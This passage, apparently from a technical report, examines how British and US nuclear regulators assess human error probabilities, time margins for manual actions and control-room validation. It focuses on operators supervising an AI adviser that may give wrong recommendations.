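A high HEP is less of a substitute for detailed analysis in Britain than it might be under the NRC's good practices. ONR advises caution when a licensee uses a conservative estimate to avoid analysing an important task. Suppose the licensee assumes that operators accept every piece of wrong advice, an HEP of 1, and the plant still meets the Basic Safety Objective, ONR's benchmark for low risk. The inspector should still ask whether the task is feasible. British law requires the licensee to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and assuming that the operator always fails does not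 help identify low-cost improvements, such as a clearer warning about missing data.

ONR's approach could waste effort on actions that barely affect the risk, although the requirement for proportionate analysis should limit this. The stronger argument is for the approach, because the calculation may have missed an error or a dependence, which would make the plant less tolerant of human failure than it appears.

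A licensee also cannot dismiss an action just because operators will seldom need it. ONR reasons that rare tasks are unfamiliar and so need more analysis. This applies to rejecting advice from a very accurate adviser, which operators will rarely have to do.

### What the regulators have said about AI

ONR has explored AI in several projects but has not so far set an HEP for people who supervise it. In 2023 it supported a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which regulators and industry work through a new technology together. The safety consultancy Adelard, part of NCC Group, wrote example safety, security and environmental cases for the project and identified the parts that were hard to justify. In April 2024 ONR published its strategic approach to AI in response to a government white paper.

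In September 2024 ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the NRC published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, and that any future rules would go through each agency's usual process. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* describes a 27-page document that covers the consequences of AI failure, the level of autonomy, and human and organisational factors.

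The three regulators see a risk that people will either second-guess everything the AI does or trust it so completely that their checking is worthless. If the AI usually works well, people may stop monitoring it, and the human is then "no longer an effective backup to the AI system". The regulators suggest using more traditional software as a guardrail, along with better training and protocols. They also want developers to guard against complacency throughout the system's life, and note that operators may need displays of uncertainty and alarms for questionable performance. These precautions are sensible, but a licensee would still have to find out whether they worked.

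### Adelard's study of AI and its supervisors

The fullest treatment is Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, completed under contract for ONR in March 2026. The published version redacts the authors' names. As a consultant's report, it recommends research but does not bind licensees or replace ONR's guides.

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software. A safety case would therefore have to rest on the whole system around the AI. The licensee could argue that the plant tolerates any AI failure, that other equipment or people prevent the failure from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. If the AI makes recommendations that an operator must accept or reject, the licensee would often depend on the second argument.

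The operator has to catch several kinds of AI failure. The AI may give false information, leave out something critical or present a biased selection. Its accuracy may decline as sensors age or the plant's operation changes, which is known as data drift. It is also more likely to behave unexpectedly when other components have failed, because such conditions are rare in its training data. Adelard calls these unwanted behaviours "pathologies" and looks for symptoms that might help an operator recognise them. Some pathologies have no symptoms, because a wrong but plausible answer can look just like a correct one.

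Human supervision works only if the operator can tell when to intervene and can then bring the plant to a safe state. Adelard identifies three main factors that determine how much supervision is needed and what form it takes:

- **Criticality.** The worse the consequences of an AI failure, the more oversight the system needs, and in some highly critical uses AI may not be an option at all.
- **Autonomy.** As the AI does more by itself, people find it harder to detect and control its failures. Oversight of a very autonomous system may amount to reading logs and checking trends, so the licensee may have to reduce its autonomy.
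- **Interface.** The display, logs and procedures determine whether an operator can question a result and diagnose a fault.

Adelard considers the most realistic arrangement for nuclear plants to be a person mediating all decisions, or the key ones. It also wants operators to be able, in a sense, to do the AI's task themselves. That may conflict with one of the commercial reasons for buying the AI, employing less skilled and cheaper staff.

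Adelard breaks supervision into steps that include sensing a problem, confirming an error, finding its cause and stopping the harm. It gives no probability, time limit or pass mark for these steps, and none of its eleven research topics covers measuring how often supervisors miss errors.

The steps would still be a good starting point for such a measurement. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators sense a problem with 80% of wrong recommendations, confirm the error in 90% of those cases and act in time in 95% of the cases they confirm. They would stop about 68% of the wrong recommendations and fail to stop the other 32%, close to the 30% in the adviser example. Raising the first figure to 95% would cut the failures to 19%. With real figures, the licensee could calculate an HEP and see which step to improve.

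When AI advises operators, the HEP would be harder to derive from task analysis alone. HRA depends on an accurate description of the system and clear criteria for success and failure, and Adelard points out that AI often lacks both. Unless someone can specify the correct recommendation for every plant condition, nobody can list every case in which the operator should reject the AI's advice. A licensee could still test operators on cases in which experts agree that the advice is wrong. This would give useful evidence about those cases, but not about failures the experts had not imagined.

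Adelard is also more sceptical than the three regulators about displays of uncertainty. It sees little evidence that an AI model's confidence score matches the probability that its answer is correct, so it thinks operators should not rely on the score. It has similar doubts about the explanations current systems give. A low score might still prompt an operator to look again, but a high score on a wrong answer could worsen automation bias. A licensee that wants credit for such a display should test it with wrong answers that carry high scores.

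Alternatively, the operator can decide first and use the AI as a check. Adelard suggests that alerting the operator whenever the two disagree, and leaving the final decision to the operator, could reduce errors in complex, frequent or monotonous tasks. Suppose the operator is wrong in 1% of cases, the AI is wrong in 2%, and their errors are independent. If the operator resolves 90% of disagreements correctly, the final decision is wrong in about 0.3% of cases. If the operator resolves only 70% correctly, it is wrong in about 0.9%, only slightly below the operator's 1% error rate without the AI.

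## Time margins for manual actions credited in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant sometimes relies on an operator to do what an automatic system or a fire barrier would otherwise do. During a fire, for example, someone may have to leave the control room and manually open a valve that closed because of a damaged cable. Before the NRC accepts such an action, the licensee has to show that crews can complete it in time. The evidence is measured in minutes, and the licensee does not need to estimate an HEP.

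The fullest guidance on fires is the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), or NUREG-1852. It is a reference for NRC staff and does not bind licensees. It covers actions taken outside the main control room to bring the reactor to hot shutdown and keep it there. In hot shutdown, the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot.

### How people came to replace fire barriers

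In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged cables for redundant safety equipment, threatening both the main system and its backup. The NRC responded in 1980 with Appendix R to Part 50, which applies to plants licensed before 1979. Where redundant equipment shares a fire area, paragraph III.G.2 gives the licensee three choices. It can install a barrier that resists fire for three hours, separate the equipment by more than 20 feet with nothing combustible in between, or install a one-hour barrier. The last two also require fire detectors and automatic suppression.

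Many plants built their fire barriers from Thermo-Lag, which turned out in the early 1990s not to last as long in a fire as it should. Inspectors later found that some licensees, instead of replacing it or separating the equipment, were relying on manual actions that the NRC had never approved. When the NRC told the industry in 2002 that this broke the rule, an industry representative replied that the practice was widespread and predated the problems with Thermo-Lag.

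Unlike a fire barrier, which works whether or not anyone notices the fire, an operator has to notice the fire, understand it and get to the right place. The NRC recognised that replacing a barrier with a person can increase risk, though perhaps only minimally if the action is simple.

### What the licensee should show

The NRC distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it within the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, "with a high success rate". A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. The NRC does not say how high the success rate must be.

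The test compares two periods:

diagnosis time + implementation time + extra time ≤ time available

Diagnosis time covers working out what is wrong and deciding to act. Implementation time covers collecting tools and procedures, travelling, doing the job and checking that it worked. The time available runs from the first cue until the consequence the action is meant to prevent.

The licensee calculates the **time available** from the behaviour of the plant and the fire. It should allow for both fast and slow fires, and for differences in air flow and detector response. It can use a deliberately pessimistic calculation or a realistic one that accounts for these uncertainties. If operators act only after equipment has failed, the licensee should assume that the failure occurs at the worst possible moment.

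To measure the time an action requires, the licensee times a demonstration by at least one established crew, chosen at random. The control room part should take place in the training simulator, with the displays the crew would see during the fire. The licensee should not pick the most recently trained crew or lay out the tools beforehand.

**Extra time** allows for whatever the demonstration leaves out. A door may be locked or a valve wheel stiff, and smoke or water on the floor may slow people down. Crews also differ in strength, memory, teamwork and how well they cope with breathing apparatus. Since a single crew may perform the demonstration in a training cycle, the extra time has to cover how all the other crews might differ from it.

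The other criteria deal with conditions that could make the measured time meaningless:

- **Environment.** Heat, radiation and gases must not stop the operator on the way there, at the equipment or on the way back. If smoke could significantly affect visibility, the licensee should generally not credit the action.
- **Equipment.** The fire must not have damaged what the operator needs to use. A short circuit can drive a motorised valve so hard that nobody can then turn it by hand.
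- **Communications.** Radios have to work in noise and, where necessary, through a face mask.
- **Procedures and training.** Written procedures should cover every action, and everyone who might perform it should practise.
- **Staffing.** Nobody should have to fight the fire and perform the manual action at the same time.

The criterion on indications is the most relevant to an AI adviser. Operators need enough information to choose the right action and confirm its result, including redundant or different instruments that would reveal a false reading. The NRC gives the example of a faulty pressure signal that is also used to calculate subcooling, which is how far the coolant is below its boiling point. Both displays are then wrong, but they may look normal because they agree. An AI adviser that uses the same signal would add a third wrong indication, probably with a convincing explanation.

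The NRC expects only a short justification when several hours are available and the task is simple. When the task is complicated and tens of minutes at most are available, it concedes that an all-or-nothing comparison of times may not be possible.

### Where the factor of two came from

In March 2005 the NRC proposed to make manual actions a fourth choice under paragraph III.G.2. Under the proposal, described in the NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005), the licensee would still have needed detectors and automatic suppression, and the actions would have had to meet acceptance criteria for feasibility and reliability. NRC staff had wanted a standard amount of extra time to go with the criteria. They searched for data to derive it from but found none they could use, so they convened six experts in April and May 2004.

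The first case involved pulling fuses to stop a fire from opening the reactor's pressure relief valves. The demonstration was assumed to take 9 minutes, and each expert privately estimated how much time a real fire might add. The estimates ranged from 1 to 30 minutes. After comparing their reasons, five of the six experts settled on 9 to 12 extra minutes, roughly doubling the original time, and the sixth settled on 18.

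In the second case, crews had to close relief valves that had already opened. The experts had little time to consider this case and did not revise their answers, which ranged from about two to nearly seven times the demonstrated time. For a longer task, realigning a cooling system, which took 24 minutes, they allowed 28 to 46 minutes in total. A variant in which the fire had already closed some of the valves took 32 minutes, and they added 11 to 27 minutes to that. They eventually agreed that a factor of at least two would give "high confidence of a low probability of failure". Part of the allowance was for noticing and correcting mistakes.

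The experts' estimates don't clearly support a multiplier. In the first three cases, the median expert added about 10, 8 and 10 minutes to demonstrated times of 9, 4.5 and 24 minutes. A fixed allowance of about 10 minutes would fit those answers better than a factor of two. The difference matters most for short actions, because doubling the time allowed for a 4-minute task leaves only 4 extra minutes to deal with a locked door or a detour around the fire. But the cases differed in other ways, and six people's judgement of four scenarios can't establish either rule. The NRC also warns that a dominant member can sway an expert panel and that the search for consensus can suppress minority views.

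The industry called the factor of two arbitrary and unprecedented. It argued that the calculations of time available were already conservative, so a further margin counted the same caution twice. This objection is fair when the calculation is conservative, but it does not apply when the calculation is realistic. Even a conservative calculation of how the plant behaves may not allow enough extra time for a slow crew.

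The NRC had hoped the proposal would reduce the number of plants asking for individual exemptions. It withdrew the proposal in March 2006 because industry commenters said that numerous plants would still need them. According to the NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2006), the commenters said these plants lacked automatic suppression, could not meet the criteria for manual actions, or both. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service also supported withdrawal, and public interest groups generally wanted the NRC to keep the existing fire rules.

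The NRC kept the criteria in NUREG-1852, which its staff use to review exemption requests. It kept the factor of two only as an illustration in an appendix, and states that licensees need not always show it. Licensees use the guidance. For example, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, a 98-page evaluation for one plant, applies it to areas covered by paragraph III.G.2.

### Thirty minutes available, twelve measured

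Suppose a fire closes a valve and operators have 30 minutes to reopen it. In the demonstration, a crew takes 5 minutes to diagnose the problem and 7 minutes to reach the valve, open it and confirm the flow. The total is 12 minutes, which leaves a margin of 18 minutes.

The licensee then estimates that a slower crew might need another 4 minutes, which leaves a margin of 14 minutes. Breathing apparatus and a wet floor might add 5 more, which leaves 9. If the licensee used the factor of two instead, it would allow 24 minutes for the action and have 6 left. The action passes both tests, provided that the 30 minutes available already accounts for a fast fire. If a fast fire would cut the time available to 20 minutes, the action fails both.

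Now the company installs an AI adviser. When the adviser is right, diagnosis takes 2 minutes. When it is wrong, diagnosis takes 15 minutes, because the crew follows the wrong advice, notices that the plant is not responding as expected and starts again. The last row shows a possible remedy, a rule that operators must use other instruments to confirm the advice within 3 minutes. If they can't, they must ignore it and make their own diagnosis, which takes the usual 5 minutes.

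| Case | Measured time | Left after adding 9 minutes | Left after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 12 minutes | 9 | 6 |
| Adviser right | 9 minutes | 12 | 12 |
| Adviser wrong | 22 minutes | 1 minute short | 14 minutes short |
| Adviser wrong, 3-minute limit | 15 minutes | 6 | 0 |

The licensee should use the 22 minutes for this test, not the average, unless it can show that the adviser would not be wrong in this kind of fire or that operators would not consult it. If the adviser is wrong 2% of the time, the average measured time is about 9.3 minutes, clearly better than 12. But a reliable action has to succeed under the varying conditions that a fire can produce, and the criterion on indications specifically covers false instrument readings caused by fire.

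The adviser failures that matter here are unlikely to be random, because the fire that closes the valve can also damage the adviser's sensors. This weakens the case for using the shorter time, which is that the NRC does not expect licensees to plan for every rare coincidence. When the NRC discusses where staff might be when a fire starts, it excludes temporary or infrequent situations, and adviser failures might qualify as infrequent if they occurred at random in 2% of cases.

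An ordinary demonstration would probably record only the 9 minutes, because the adviser is usually right. Measuring the 22 minutes requires someone to feed the adviser false data or plant a wrong recommendation.

The 3-minute rule makes the action acceptable again, but it meets the factor of two with no time to spare. The rule depends on operators admitting after 3 minutes that they have not confirmed the advice, and someone would need to observe in the simulator whether they do.

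### From spare minutes to reliability

A time margin quantifies human performance, but it is not a human error probability (HEP). The 18 spare minutes describe one crew on one occasion. To estimate the probability of running out of time from them, an analyst needs to know how much crews vary, which can't be learned from one demonstration.

Suppose crew times have a median of 12 minutes and follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve that suits tasks in which a few crews take much longer than the rest. The table shows the chance that a crew runs out of time if it has 30 minutes, as in the example, or 24, the minimum that satisfies the factor of two.

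| Middle two-thirds of crews take | Chance of exceeding 30 minutes | Chance of exceeding 24 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 16 minutes | about 0.1% | about 1% |
| 7 to 22 minutes | about 6% | about 12% |

So the same time margin can correspond to failure probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 50. The crew in the demonstration may also have been faster than most. If the true median time is 16 minutes, the 0.1% failure probability rises to about 2%.

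In the 2004 discussions, 95% confidence in a failure probability of 1% was given as an example of the intended reliability, but the participants thought specific numerical goals were impractical. On the figures above, a factor of two could achieve a 1% failure probability if crews were fairly consistent, but the probability would be much higher if they were not.

A single successful demonstration provides little statistical support. If it is treated as one pass-or-fail trial, the upper bound on the failure probability is 95%, at 95% confidence. This bound is too pessimistic because it ignores how quickly the crew finished, and finishing in 12 of the 30 available minutes is better evidence than finishing in 29. Timing several crews would help much more, and might take less work than arguing about the right multiplier.

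Crews can also fail by getting the task wrong with time to spare, and more crews would still not address this. Extra time helps when something prompts the operator to reconsider, such as a valve that shows no flow. But an operator who accepts a plausible wrong diagnosis and sees nothing to contradict it will not use the extra time, however long it is. The 22 minutes in the example is based on the assumption that the crew eventually discovers the adviser's mistake. If 30% of crews never do, the probability of failure when the advice is wrong is at least 30%, whatever the time margin.

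The time test is much easier to check than a human error probability. An inspector can time a crew and notice if a ladder is missing or the radio does not work. For simple actions with hours to spare, reasonable disagreement about how much crews vary would hardly change the conclusion. Passing the test is weakest as evidence of reliability when time is short and the diagnosis is difficult, which is also when a company would most want an AI adviser.

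### Backing up digital safety systems

NRC reviewers apply a similar test to digital protection systems. Redundant channels that run the same software can all fail because of the same defect, leaving the plant without its automatic response to an accident. Defences against such failures can include an action by the operator. Branch Technical Position 7-19 is the NRC's guidance for reviewing these defences, and Appendix 18-A to Chapter 18 of the Standard Review Plan, the NRC's manual for its reviewers, gives guidance on whether to credit the operator's action.

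The applicant again compares the time available with the time operators need, first by analysis and later in trials with operators. These trials include integrated system validation, which tests crews on the complete control room design. Operators also need displays and controls that the software failure has not disabled.

These actions often take place in the control room, so travel and smoke matter less than they do in a fire, and diagnosis takes up more of the total time. This increases both the benefit of correct advice from an AI adviser and the harm from incorrect advice. If the adviser gets its data from the failed protection system, it is likely to be wrong when the manual action is needed. A licensee that wants to credit the time saved by faster diagnosis would have to show that the adviser's data and software are independent of that system.

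### Changes to actions the plant already relies on

A plant may also add an adviser to an action that the NRC accepted years ago. The relevant guidance is the NRC's NUREG-1764, *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (February 2004), which covers many of the same subjects as the fire criteria, including the working environment, communications and staffing. In the passages that the NRC quotes in its fire guidance, reviewers look for a walkthrough of the action under realistic conditions, including any complications that could affect the crew.

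Wrong advice seems to be such a factor. Even if the valve, the procedure and the 30 minutes are unchanged, the 12-minute measurement no longer applies, because it came from crews who made their own diagnosis.

The guidance may soon change. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) lists the NRC's current human factors research, which includes updating guidance for reviewing changes to important human actions. That description matches the subject of NUREG-1764, though the paper does not name it. Morrow and Hughes Green, both NRC psychologists, also expect operators of advanced reactors to have long periods of low engagement followed by sudden spikes in mental demand. Crews are already alert when they report for a demonstration, so the diagnosis times recorded there may be too short for operators who have spent a quiet night watching an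 AI adviser that is nearly always right.

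## Control room reviews by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

When a company applies for a reactor licence, a design certification or a licence amendment, NRC staff can review its human factors engineering (HFE), the work of fitting tasks, displays, procedures and training to human abilities and limits. Their main guide is the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). The current version, Revision 3, dates from November 2012. Human error probabilities (HEPs) help determine which actions get the closest attention, but the review does not produce any. Its main test is whether real crews can run a simulated plant safely.

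10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(iii), one of the rules that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, requires a control room that reflects "state-of-the-art human factors principles". The NRC interprets these as principles that specialists accept when the company prepares its design and that are supported by a peer-reviewed standard, research or industrial practice. NRC staff review designs against NUREG-0711, which does not bind applicants. This guidance has addressed new technology from the start. The National Academies' *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) quotes a warning from the 1994 edition that computer-based interfaces could "spawn new types of human error".

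### From past problems to a new display

NUREG-0711 divides the review into twelve elements, starting with whether the company has a qualified human factors engineering (HFE) team with enough authority. For most of the others, the company submits either finished results or a plan describing its method, followed later by the results. A company that wanted to install an AI adviser to diagnose accidents and recommend actions, for example, would make these submissions.

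The company first reviews operating experience. It looks for problems in earlier designs, interviews operators and checks whether actions that mattered for safety in older plants still matter in the new one. If no earlier plant used the technology, the company should look at other facilities that use it. Experience from outside the nuclear industry can count, so evidence of automation bias among pilots could be relevant.

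The company then lists the functions that keep the plant safe and assigns each to people, automation or both. An action that must follow a pump failure within seconds should probably be automatic. A function that needs knowledge and judgement should go to people, and the company may also leave them some work to keep them alert. The NRC's scale runs from manual control to full automation. Its intermediate levels include "operation by consent", in which automation takes control when an operator directs it to. An adviser does not fit this scale well, because the operator keeps control of the equipment while the software takes over much of the thinking. But the NRC also expects the company to include in the operator's job the work of monitoring automation, noticing its failures and taking over from it, so the company has to plan for the work of checking the adviser.

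Task analysis breaks each function into specific tasks. For each task, the company estimates the time, workload and number of people required, and lists the information and controls they need. The analysis should cover the use of automated aids and what operators do when automation fails. For the adviser, it should identify the instruments that would show a diagnosis is wrong. For important actions, the company also compares the time required, plus a margin, with the time available. It then adds up the tasks to see whether the crew is large enough.

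### Choosing the actions that matter most

For the review, the company lists its important human actions. Some come from the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and its human reliability analysis. Others come from safety analyses that credit operators with stopping an accident or taking over from a digital protection system that has failed. Any action credited in these safety analyses goes on the list, even if it has little weight in the PRA. Before 2012, the NRC called this element of the review "Human Reliability Analysis". It changed the name when it added the actions from the safety analyses.

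A PRA can identify important operator actions using two common measures. Risk achievement worth is how many times higher the core damage frequency would be if operators always failed at the action, and risk reduction worth is how many times lower it would be if they never failed. NUREG-0711 mentions both as ways to choose systems for testing, and analysts can also apply them to human actions.

Take the earlier accident that happens once in 1,000 years, with an automatic backup that fails once in 100 demands. Suppose all other accidents together damage the core 9 times in 10 million years.

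| HEP for diagnosing the accident | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (adviser rated as a good interface) | 11.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 (no adviser) | 10.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 (adviser rated as misleading) | 1.8 | 6.6 |

At least one measure is high in every row, so a company that uses both measures would probably put the diagnosis on its list whichever rating it gave the adviser. Using an HEP this way is much less demanding than using it to calculate the plant's risk, where choosing between the same two ratings changed the result by a factor of 100.

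The company must then explain how its design, procedures and training make errors in the listed actions less likely and easier to catch. This element produces the list of actions, which can be hard to check because the actions may be scattered over several tables in the safety report. The NRC notes that this has delayed reviews.

### Checking the interface

The company designs its displays and controls to written guidelines, either its own or the NRC's. It then checks the displays and controls against the task analysis, to see whether operators have everything they need, and against the guidelines, where an item passes only if every instance complies. The company has to record, track and assess any failure as a "human engineering discrepancy".

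If the task analysis shows that operators need a separate water-level reading to check the adviser, but the screen displays only the level that the adviser calculated, that is a discrepancy even if nobody has made a mistake. A display that no task requires is also a discrepancy, because it adds clutter. These checks cost less than simulator trials and can find a missing instrument while it is still easy to add, but they cannot show whether operators will look at it.

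Staff at the NRC review procedures and training under a separate chapter of the Standard Review Plan, though the crews use both in the final test.

### Putting crews in the simulator

That test is integrated system validation, in which operators run realistic scenarios on the complete design. The simulator should reproduce the displays, procedures, lighting, noise and delays of the real control room. The people who run the test should have had no part in the design. The participants should represent the plant's operators in qualifications, experience and age. The company should not choose its best crews or people who took part in earlier evaluations.

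#### Scenarios

The scenarios should include every important human action, the accident sequences that dominate the plant's risk, and failures of instruments, displays and automation. They should also include tasks that no detailed procedure covers. The NRC's example is a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak into the normally clean steam system, while the radiation monitors there have failed. Operators then lack the main sign of the accident, and the small changes in pressure and water level could have other causes. This would be an excellent test of an AI adviser, because one that relies on the failed monitors could confidently rule out the accident that is happening.

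Other scenarios should put pressure on the crew through heavy workload, a sudden change from quiet to busy, or conditions chosen to cause errors, so that the company can see whether the crew recovers. The NRC warns against favouring textbook accidents, scenarios that are easy to run and those in which only a good outcome is likely. A reviewer could reasonably ask for a scenario with wrong AI advice, even though the NRC's list does not name it, because the list covers failed automation and conditions chosen to cause errors.

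#### Measures

For each scenario, the company has to specify in advance what it will measure and what result is acceptable. A criterion can come from an engineering requirement, from performance with one or more earlier systems, or from expert judgement. The NRC won't accept a plan that leaves the details to be worked out later.

Pass/fail measures determine whether the test validates the design, and diagnostic measures help explain what happened. For the broken tube, the company might require crews to isolate the damaged steam generator within a set time. As diagnostic measures, it might record when crews first doubted the adviser, how well they understood the state of the plant and how heavy their workload was. It should also note any necessary tasks they left out and any departures from the expected actions.

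The choice of pass/fail measures can determine whether a crew fails for accepting bad AI advice. Suppose a crew accepts a wrong diagnosis, but an automatic system keeps the plant within its limits. If the state of the plant is the only pass/fail measure, the crew passes, and its error appears only in the diagnostic data.

#### Test design

Each crew should face a similar range of scenarios, in varying order so that the easy one does not always come first. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because randomisation controls bias only when there are many crews. Testers can unintentionally give away the right response, and participants may try to please them, to influence the outcome, or to excel because someone is watching. Standard briefings and scripted replies reduce these effects. The NRC refers applicants to *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues,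 1997) for more on the method.

Crews are likely to be more alert in these tests than on an ordinary night shift, as they are in a timed demonstration. A good result when crews are given wrong advice may therefore overstate how well they would do on an ordinary shift, and a bad result is more worrying for the same reason.

### What six crews can show

The NRC's criteria for selecting participants and assigning scenarios set no minimum number of crews. Suppose six crews each face one scenario with wrong advice, and all six reject it. The 95% upper bound on the probability that a crew accepts wrong advice is then about 39%, by the formula for error-free trials. The table shows this bound for other numbers of crews, and the chance that at least one crew would accept the advice if the true probability were 30% or 1%.

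| Crews that face the scenario | Upper bound if none accepts the advice | Chance of exposing a 30% problem | Chance of exposing a 1% problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 51% | 2% |
| 6 | 39% | 88% | 6% |
| 10 | 26% | 97% | 10% |

If the company divides its scenarios among the crews, only two of the six crews might face this scenario, and the first row would apply. Giving each crew four different wrong recommendations would produce 24 trials, but the upper bound would be about 12% only if the trials were independent.

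So the conclusion from a validation has to rest mainly on the argument that varied and difficult scenarios, realistic conditions and representative crews would have revealed any serious weakness, and less on statistics. When performance falls short, the company must assess how important each discrepancy is and correct the important ones, and NRC staff check the corrections.

This is a good way to find faults in a design. A fault that misleads 30% of crews will probably affect at least one of the six, and the recordings and interviews may show why. The designer could not work out what to change from an HEP alone. The method would expose faults like the stuck water-level readings that caused seven of ten crews to fail in the earlier simulator study. Diagnostic measures can also reveal a problem when every crew passes, for example if several nearly followed the bad advice.

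But the same test can hardly distinguish a small error probability from a moderate one. If crews accept wrong advice 1% of the time, about 94% of six-crew tests will end without an error. Even if they accept it 10% of the time, 53% will. This is a problem when someone uses the result to support a specific error probability. Under NUREG-0711, the company should use validation to test the PRA's assumptions about important human actions before the final calculation of risk. Six crews can test assumptions about how people reach a diagnosis, such as which instruments they consult. If several crews fail, that can also discredit a very low HEP. But six successes, like the ten in the earlier example, cannot establish an HEP as low as 0.005.

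Validation also comes late. An Idaho National Laboratory report on modernising control rooms describes NUREG-0711 as largely "summative", meaning it is intended more to catalogue final products than to guide the work. The report recommends first evaluating the existing control room, including how operators perform in it. That would be especially useful when assessing an AI adviser, because it would show how often crews reach a wrong diagnosis without one.

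Even so, a handful of crews would support only a rough comparison. Suppose one of six crews misdiagnoses the accident without the adviser, and three of six misdiagnose it when the adviser gives wrong advice. If the advice had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 27% of the time. The company would have to rely on what the crews said and did to judge whether the adviser had misled them.

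### After the plant starts

In the two elements that remain after validation, the company confirms that the control room it built matches the design it tested, and it sets up a programme to monitor human performance in service. The programme should give adequate assurance that the validation's conclusions still hold over time and that later changes do not significantly reduce safety. The company can make the programme part of its existing training and its system for correcting problems.

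The company would have to use regular training to look for the carelessness that crews may develop after months of good advice. This training could also supply some of the missing data. If six crews each faced four wrong recommendations a year, the plant would collect 24 trials a year. It would need about twelve and a half years to reach the 299 error-free trials that support a human error probability below 1%, and the supplier would surely have changed the adviser by then. Ten plants with the same adviser could reach that number in about fifteen months if they pooled their results, although the independence problem would remain.

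### Smaller reviews for new reactors

NUREG-0711 was written for large water-cooled reactors with conventional control rooms. Some new designs may have simple panels in place of a control room, few or no operators on site, or no human actions credited in the safety analysis. Researchers who studied eight small advanced reactors for the NRC identified five human factors issues that need attention, including autonomous operation, remote operation and how to identify the important human actions.

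Part 53 applies the Three Mile Island principle to more than the control room. Morrow and Hughes Green quote 10 CFR 53.730(a), under which "the plant design must reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people are expected to perform or support safety or emergency functions. Other paragraphs of 53.730 cover the concept of operations (how people and automation will run the plant), function allocation, operating experience and staffing. Several steps that NUREG-0711 describes as guidance therefore have a basis in regulation for plants licensed under Part 53. The NRC's list of these provisions has no separate entry for validation, so reviewers would presumably ask for it under paragraph (a).

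Part 53 also classifies plants by whether people must act to limit the consequences of an event. Plants where they must are "interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities", and the rest are "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". The classification strongly affects how much HFE work the NRC expects. A self-reliant plant should still be able to control an accident if an operator wrongly does nothing on an adviser's recommendation. However, a reviewer would still want to know whether an operator who followed bad advice could disable one of the features that make the plant self-reliant.

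In March 2026 the NRC issued the final version of its interim guidance on scalable review plans, DRO-ISG-2023-03, which tells staff how to fit the review to the plant. The reviewer first describes the plant and how people will operate it, then picks out the features that matter most for safety and are likely to challenge human performance. The reviewer then decides which human factors engineering activities to review for each feature and which standards to apply, and combines these choices into a plan. The guidance applies to Part 53 applications, and staff may also use it for some smaller or unconventional reactors under the older rules.

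A reviewer could use this flexibility to examine an AI adviser closely and spend little time on a familiar pump display. But an early judgement about risk could remove a subject from the review before anyone has tested it. Part 53 allows other systematic risk evaluations in place of a PRA, so the guidance extends its risk concepts to them. The list of important human actions could then come from an analysis that contains no HEPs.

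### What the NRC offers on AI advice

The NRC's interface guidelines are in NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. The current edition (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) has sections on automation systems, computer-based procedures and degraded equipment. The 2026 revision added a section on how displays and other resources work together and made minor updates to five others. The sections on automation and degraded equipment were not among them, so their content probably dates largely from the previous edition, of July 2020. The guidelines cover the physical and functional characteristics of an interface. A reviewer can use them to judge how an adviser presents its recommendation, but a display could comply with them even if operators accepted 30% of wrong advice.

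The most relevant research on bad inputs is *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (NUREG/CR-7264), by O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues (2025). They used experiments, plant experience and past failures to examine how failing digital systems affect operators and how an interface should help people notice and manage the failure. The report came out in December 2025, but its guidance was already in the 2020 edition of NUREG-0700. NRC staff published the report mainly to preserve a record of how they had developed the guidance. The guidance applies naturally to an adviser whose sensors have failed, but an adviser can also be wrong when every sensor works, and then there is no degraded equipment to detect.

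Morrow and Hughes Green describe two Research Information Letters from 2026 that prepare for future guidance. RIL 2026-01 identifies the human factors challenges of running reactors remotely and makes recommendations for guidance, while RIL 2026-02 defines autonomous operation and considers what review guidance the NRC will need. Morrow and Hughes Green point out that a highly autonomous plant that still expects operators to step in during unforeseen events poses different problems from one that gives them only a basic shutdown control. An AI adviser resembles the first, harder case, because its value depends on someone knowing when to overrule it.

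The NRC also commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to study where AI might conflict with existing NRC rules. The institute found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides and sorted them into eight categories, according to Nuclear Engineering International. One category covers training and human factors engineering, including whether training should cover only the controls that people still operate and whether AI systems need a switch for handing control back to them. The institute found that most regulations require an action without specifying that a human must perform it. It suggested that writing new guides on issues common to many uses of AI might be more practical than amending the old ones one by one. The study focused mainly on AI that replaces human action, but AI that only advises a person may fit the existing guides and still make that person less reliable.

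At the NRC's 2026 conference, Morrow and Bye discussed human-AI operations with speakers from Idaho National Laboratory and the reactor company Westinghouse in a session titled *Me, Myself, and AI*. The session set no requirements.

The published summaries of these documents mention no performance measure for reliance on AI, but NUREG-0711 leaves the choice of measures to the applicant, so a company could propose its own. In scenarios where the AI gives a wrong recommendation, the company could make rejecting it a pass/fail measure. It could also record how often crews reject sound recommendations, because a crew that ignored the AI completely would otherwise get a perfect score.

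## Assumed pilot responses in aircraft certification

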